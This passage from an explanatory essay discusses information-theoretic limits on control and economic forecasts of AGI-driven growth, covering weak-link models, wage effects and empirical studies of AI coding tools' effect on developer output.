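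An AI system that reads the news faster than other traders is mostly in the gambler's position, while one that finds a better crop is in the farmer's. In both cases, the value of the system's answers depends on which decisions they change and how much money or land those decisions affect.

### How much control an observation allows

Although physics doesn't limit the value of a bit, information theory does limit how much a bit can help a machine to control something. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured control by how far a machine reduces the entropy of a system, so that the system ends up in a more predictable state. They proved that

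$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the reduction achieved by a machine that observes the system first, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction that a blind machine can achieve. $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the system's starting state and the machine's action. Each bit observed therefore buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

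In a simple example, a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a machine can either flip it or leave it alone. If the machine can't detect the switch's position, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards. If it can, it can flip the switch only when it is on, so the switch always ends up off. One observed bit has then removed one bit of entropy. A machine that could force the switch off from either position could do so without observing it, but forcing it off erases a bit and must release at least Landauer's minimum heat.

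The proof relies on the fact that once a machine has looked and chosen an action, it is in the same position as a blind machine that started with a narrower range of possible states. From there, it can reduce the entropy by at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$. Looking contributes only the narrowing, which is $I(X;C)$ bits on average.

The theorem judges the blind machine from its best possible starting conditions, and *Proof Explained* warns that the result fails otherwise. In its example, a machine must match a five-digit binary number. A correct match resets the number to 00000, while a wrong one replaces it with any of the other 31 numbers at random. Suppose the number is either 00001 or 11111, with equal probability. A machine that observes the number always gets 00000, which removes one bit of entropy. A blind machine is wrong half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 3.5,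 so one observed bit makes a difference of about 3.5 bits from this start. The theorem still holds because the best a blind machine can do from any start is to leave the entropy unchanged, which happens when the number is certain from the beginning.

The theorem is most useful for systems that drift out of control on their own. If small uncertainties about a chaotic system double at every step, a controller has to observe at least one bit per step to stop them from growing. But the inequality covers only a single step, and *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for many steps "very weak". Touchette and Lloyd also acknowledge that predictability is only part of control. A heating system stuck at 45 degrees keeps the temperature predictable but uncomfortable.

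### Fifty bits that open a lock

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can add. He measured optimization by giving an agent a randomly chosen goal and counting how many bits someone could learn about that goal from the outcome. An agent that can set ten switches however it likes has ten bits of optimization by this measure. Wentworth conjectured that observing $n$ bits could add at most $n$ bits of optimization.

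He then found a counterexample. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a million switches, all of which stay off if the password is wrong. An agent that has to guess the password succeeds once in $2^{50}$ attempts, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit. An agent that has learned the password by observing 50 bits can set all the switches, which amounts to a million bits of optimization.

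This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, who measured how predictable the outcome is. The blind agent looks successful by that measure, because its guess is almost always wrong and every switch is then off. The million bits come from the agent's own choice of settings, not from the password.

Wentworth then wondered whether observing one bit could at most double an agent's control. In one example from the discussion, a message gets through only if its last digit matches a hidden bit, and knowing that bit roughly doubles how much the agent can send. One argument for such a limit is that an agent can always guess a hidden bit and be right half the time, but a wrong guess can also scramble the result. With Touchette and Lloyd's switch, observing one bit more than doubles the agent's control, raising it from zero to one bit. Another participant saw no reason to expect a limit, and nobody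 in the discussion proved one.

Some objected that the example is artificial, since the world doesn't usually work like a lock and somebody has to build the lock first. One commenter answered that a little knowledge is often very useful. For example, knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer, lets people produce enormous amounts of food. A critic replied that this knowledge fits into a few bits because it describes a law of nature that holds everywhere, but that people needed many experiments to discover it.

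The effort needed to obtain a few bits can be very large or very small. Guessing the 50-bit password at a million tries per second would take about 18 years on average, while someone who finds it written on a note gets the same 50 bits by reading it.

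## Claims that AGI would bring large, cheap economic gains

A good forecast is worth more when it guides more economic activity, and a machine that could do most human work could be used across the whole economy. Some researchers think such machines could make world output grow ten times as fast as it does now. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as output rising by more than 30% a year. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives, and that putting the chance below 20% is unreasonable.

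### Labour that money can buy

Investment can add machines to an economy but not people to run them, so each extra machine is worth less than the last. If AI systems could do people's jobs, money could buy more labour too. An economy that doubled both its machines and its workers could double its output, and the extra output would help pay for the next doubling.

Research would speed this up. Let $d$ be the percentage by which output rises when every input that money can buy rises by 1%. Let $r$ be the returns to research, defined as in the model of self-improving AI. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth keeps accelerating if

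$$d + r > 1.$$

They take $r \approx 0.32$ from an estimate for the US economy, so $d$ only has to exceed 0.68. If money can buy every physical input, $d$ is 1. It is lower if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. (The self-improving AI needed $r$ above one because its number of chips was fixed.)

Growth could be explosive even if research stopped. In a standard model where labour receives 70% of income, output grows by more than 30% a year if

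$$c \le \$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7},$$

where $c$ is the cost of building an AI system that replaces one worker, and $s$ is the share of output that people save and invest. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an AI worker needs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. At 2023 prices, that much hardware cost about $15,000, so an economy that invested 20% of its output would just reach 30% growth. In this model, a tenfold rise in $c$ cuts the growth rate by a factor of five:

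| FLOP per second to replace a worker | Cost per AI worker | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | $1,500 | 150% |
| 10¹⁵ | $15,000 | 30% |
| 10¹⁶ | $150,000 | 6% |
| 10¹⁷ | $1.5 million | 1.2% |

All four requirements are within the range that Carlsmith considers plausible, so the model is consistent with both a boom and something like ordinary growth. The table also leaves out wear and the cost of robots. If machines lost 30% of their value each year, the economy in the second row would have to invest 40% of its output to grow at the same rate. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an industrial robot at around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth in the second row would fall to about 7%.

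Other omissions make the estimate too cautious. Computing gets cheaper every year, and better software might do a person's job with less computation than a brain uses. A company could also copy its best AI worker, and each copy would cost little more than the computing needed to run it.

Erdil and Besiroglu take especially seriously the objection that AI workers would have to raise consumption per person, which may be harder than feeding and housing more people in the same way. A country with twice as many people, by comparison, may produce twice as much without making anyone richer. They answer that giving everyone the living standard of the rich would multiply output many times without any new technology. That seems right for housing, but less so for goods valued for their scarcity.

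### Wages and the price of computation

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, asks who would receive the income. He assumes that computers can eventually do every job with a finite amount of computation, controlling machines where the work is physical, and that the total supply of computation grows without limit.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or food. Computers eventually take over all such work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. Other work, perhaps live performance or hospitality, might stay with people because it isn't worth the computation. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

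$$Y = A\Big(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\Big).$$

Here $Q$ is the total amount of computation, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, $c_s$ is the computation needed to replace one of them, and $A$ is the output from one unit of computation. A person's work frees $c_s$ units of computation for other uses, so the wage is $A c_s$. Computation at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second costs about $12,500 a year, including electricity, based on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for an H100. An employer who could replace a worker with that much computation would have no reason to pay the worker more than $12,500 a year.

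Suppose people's work is equivalent to 100 units of computation and computers supply another 900. People then receive 10% of all income. If computers later supply 9,000 units, people earn the same wages, but their share falls to about 1%. In Restrepo's model, this share approaches zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers.

Total wages still end up at least as high as before AGI. If they didn't, workers could set up a zone without AI and earn their old incomes there. A wage of $12,500 would therefore have to buy as much as the old wage did, because goods would be much cheaper. Restrepo notes that this argument fails if production also needs scarce land or energy, since workers in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

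Restrepo concludes that AGI need not cause runaway growth, even if computers do all the research. With $r$ at 0.32, output would grow 1.32 times as fast as computation. But he takes the growth of computation as given, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu let the economy spend its output on more computation. Their conclusions differ because of these assumptions, which neither model tests.

### What more intelligence can't speed up

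Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to bring enormous benefits, but unevenly. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes measuring the "marginal returns to intelligence", the extra output from a little more intelligence, as economists do for labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent machine in the same way:

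- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and so do experiments on them.
- **Missing data.** Some questions need measurements that nobody has made.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are too complicated or chaotic to predict far ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and public opposition can block a good idea.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

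Amodei disagrees that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. He says he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster. The list is useful for judging a single project, such as a new vaccine, but not for calculating how much the whole economy would gain. The economics of weak links provides a way to calculate that.

### If 60% of the work became free

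Suppose that out of every $100 a builder spends on houses, $60 pays for design, permits and bookkeeping, and $40 for construction. If AI did the $60 worth of work for free and each house still needed as much construction, the builder could build 2.5 times as many houses for the same money. If AI instead cut the cost of that work to a tenth, the same houses would cost $46, and the builder could afford about 2.2 times as many.

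To reach 2.5, the builder has to spend the whole $60 on more construction. If every bricklayer is already busy and the bookkeepers can't lay bricks, the number of houses doesn't rise.

Builders may also find ways to use more of the free work and less of the scarce work, such as designs that go up faster. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$. It is zero when production needs every task in fixed proportions, and rises as one task can more easily stand in for another. Let $f$ be the share of costs that remains, here 0.4. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the labour and machines in the remaining tasks stay as they were, and find that output rises by a factor of

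$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Erdil and Besiroglu let the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, which changes the exponent to $1/(1-\sigma)$. With 60% of the work free, the two formulas give:

| Elasticity, σ | Freed workers and machines stay idle | Freed workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 39 |

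The maximum is 2.5 only if production needs tasks in fixed proportions, or if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is at most 0.5 and workers don't move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If the elasticity is one or more, free work in some tasks would make output unlimited, even if people still did all the others.

The answer also changes if machines start doing the other 40%. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions and all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises 5-fold when machines do 80% of the work for free, 50-fold at 98% and 100-fold at 99%. The first 1% adds only 1% to output, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it. Economic data could therefore show little effect for a long time before growth suddenly took off.

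If machines do everything, this formula no longer sets a limit, and output depends on how many machines there are. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, AI adds nine times the existing input to every task, which raises output only tenfold. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers.

### One equation, very different forecasts

Using an elasticity of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 2%, because software accounts for only about 2% of GDP. They value all cognitive work at a third of GDP, and making it free would raise output by less than a fifth, assuming every displaced office worker stays idle. If all those workers could move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as anyone else, the same equation would give a gain of nearly 80%.

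Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, give an example in which output rises 100-fold. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, that 90% of the work is automated instead of a third, and that the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

The evidence on the elasticity favours Jones and Tonetti, though not decisively. They cite studies of how easily machines replace workers, with average estimates from 0.3 to 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks should be even lower. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti point out that the share of US business income paid for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This is what we would expect if the elasticity is low, because when an input becomes abundant, its price falls faster than its use grows. But AGI could take over tasks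 that computers left to people, so the history of computers is an imperfect guide.

Jones and Tonetti forecast growth by simulating an economy that gradually automates both production and research. If automation continues at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060. Both forecasts rely on ChatGPT's rough estimates of which tasks firms had automated in each year, and Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary.

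In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor objects that even the faster simulation reaches only 13% growth by 2040. He or she expects at least 30% by then, on the view that AI will automate work sooner than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups disagree mainly about how much weak links will constrain growth. The equation is consistent with either forecast. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones says that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The forecasts differ on how soon that will happen, which can't be determined from the history of slower automation.

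### More code, but not many more programs

Software is the best place to look for weak links because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

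The table shows how much each kind of output grew among developers who used all three generations of tools, from programs that suggest the next line to agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for approval) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
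| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits came with only a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues think human work such as reviewing code holds back the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it, close to the figure Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google's Play Store, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

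These results probably understate what programmers gained. The average release contained about twice as many commits as before, and a count of releases does not measure improvements within each one. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use. On the other hand, developers chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps just as they were starting a busy project. The researchers checked for this by running the same comparison on tools without AI.

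Random assignment avoids that problem, but the largest trials tested older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three company trials covering 4,867 developers. Those with access to an AI code-completion assistant finished 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are changes that pass review and enter the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit their use of AI tools, so it is closer to a best case than an average one.

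It reached the target after ten months. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the typical request got larger. After accounting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He et al. attribute a 46% increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. They think those methods understate a gain that grows with experience. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the effect in older ones could have been due to chance.

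Code review became the bottleneck because the company's pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had to handle twice as many. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, but that measure misses bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

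The gain also became more expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so the AI cost per pull request grew more than tenfold. Even so, $856 a month is about $10,000 a year, far less than an engineer's salary, so the tool is a bargain for the company if AI lets a developer do 46% more useful work.

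It is harder to say whether AI companies will earn back what they invest. Epoch AI's quarterly estimate implies that Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing. Covering that would take almost four million developers who each spent as much as those at this company. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70% of developers said they used AI every day, so low adoption doesn't explain the modest gains in finished software.

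Software alone also can't transform the economy. If software is 2% of GDP, a 30% increase in the industry's output would directly add about 0.6% to GDP. Economists disagree about AI's effect across all industries. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and another that it will add 0.7 points a year.

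### Physical, informational and institutional limits

These economic models all produce slow growth without assuming a physical limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that $4.4 \times 10^{16}$ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. One per cent of that could run about 750 billion AI workers, each using $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, on Rubin chips at peak 16-bit efficiency. That is more than ninety workers for every living person, or nine at a tenth of peak efficiency. Cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land. Growth of 30% a year could therefore continue for more than a decade before it ran short of sunlight or land, though building the power stations and chip factories quickly enough would be a problem much sooner.

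Their most generous figure is $10^{40}$ FLOP a year on Earth, which they think seems feasible if only fundamental physics sets the limit. Even if conventional chips reached the 16-bit efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues forecast, this much computation would take about 25 times as much power as all that sunlight provides. Reaching it would need a different kind of hardware, such as reversible computers.

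Informational limits are harder to fit into these models. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four for research and planning and six for trials. Even if thinking were instant and free, the six years of trials would remain, because only patients can supply the missing data. Better predictions of which drugs will work could avoid many failed trials, and a company with enough money and volunteers could run hundreds of trials at once. The six-year wait therefore delays the first results more than it limits how many drugs eventually reach patients.

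Restrepo leaves out this kind of delay by assuming that computers can do any scientific job with a finite amount of computation. Jones and Tonetti's equation can include it as a task that AI doesn't speed up. They assume that people get only 0.5% better each year at the tasks they still do, but a six-year trial might not get any faster.

Institutional limits depend on what people decide. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that held back would give up a great deal of wealth and military power. They point out that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers evaded the bans and Parliament eventually repealed them. This is only one example, and the bans were meant to keep the technology from foreigners rather than to stop its use in England.

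Some people may also insist on a human teacher or therapist, however good the machines are. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this applies to 5% to 10% of economic tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7, output could still rise by a factor of more than a thousand. If it applies to 25% of tasks and the elasticity is one-third, they calculate that output would rise by a factor of eight.

Institutional limits can loosen quickly when money is at stake. The company that He and colleagues studied changed how it reviewed most of its code in less than a year, without a new law or scientific discovery. Hospitals and courts would probably change more slowly, because their mistakes are harder to undo and the law often requires a person to take responsibility.
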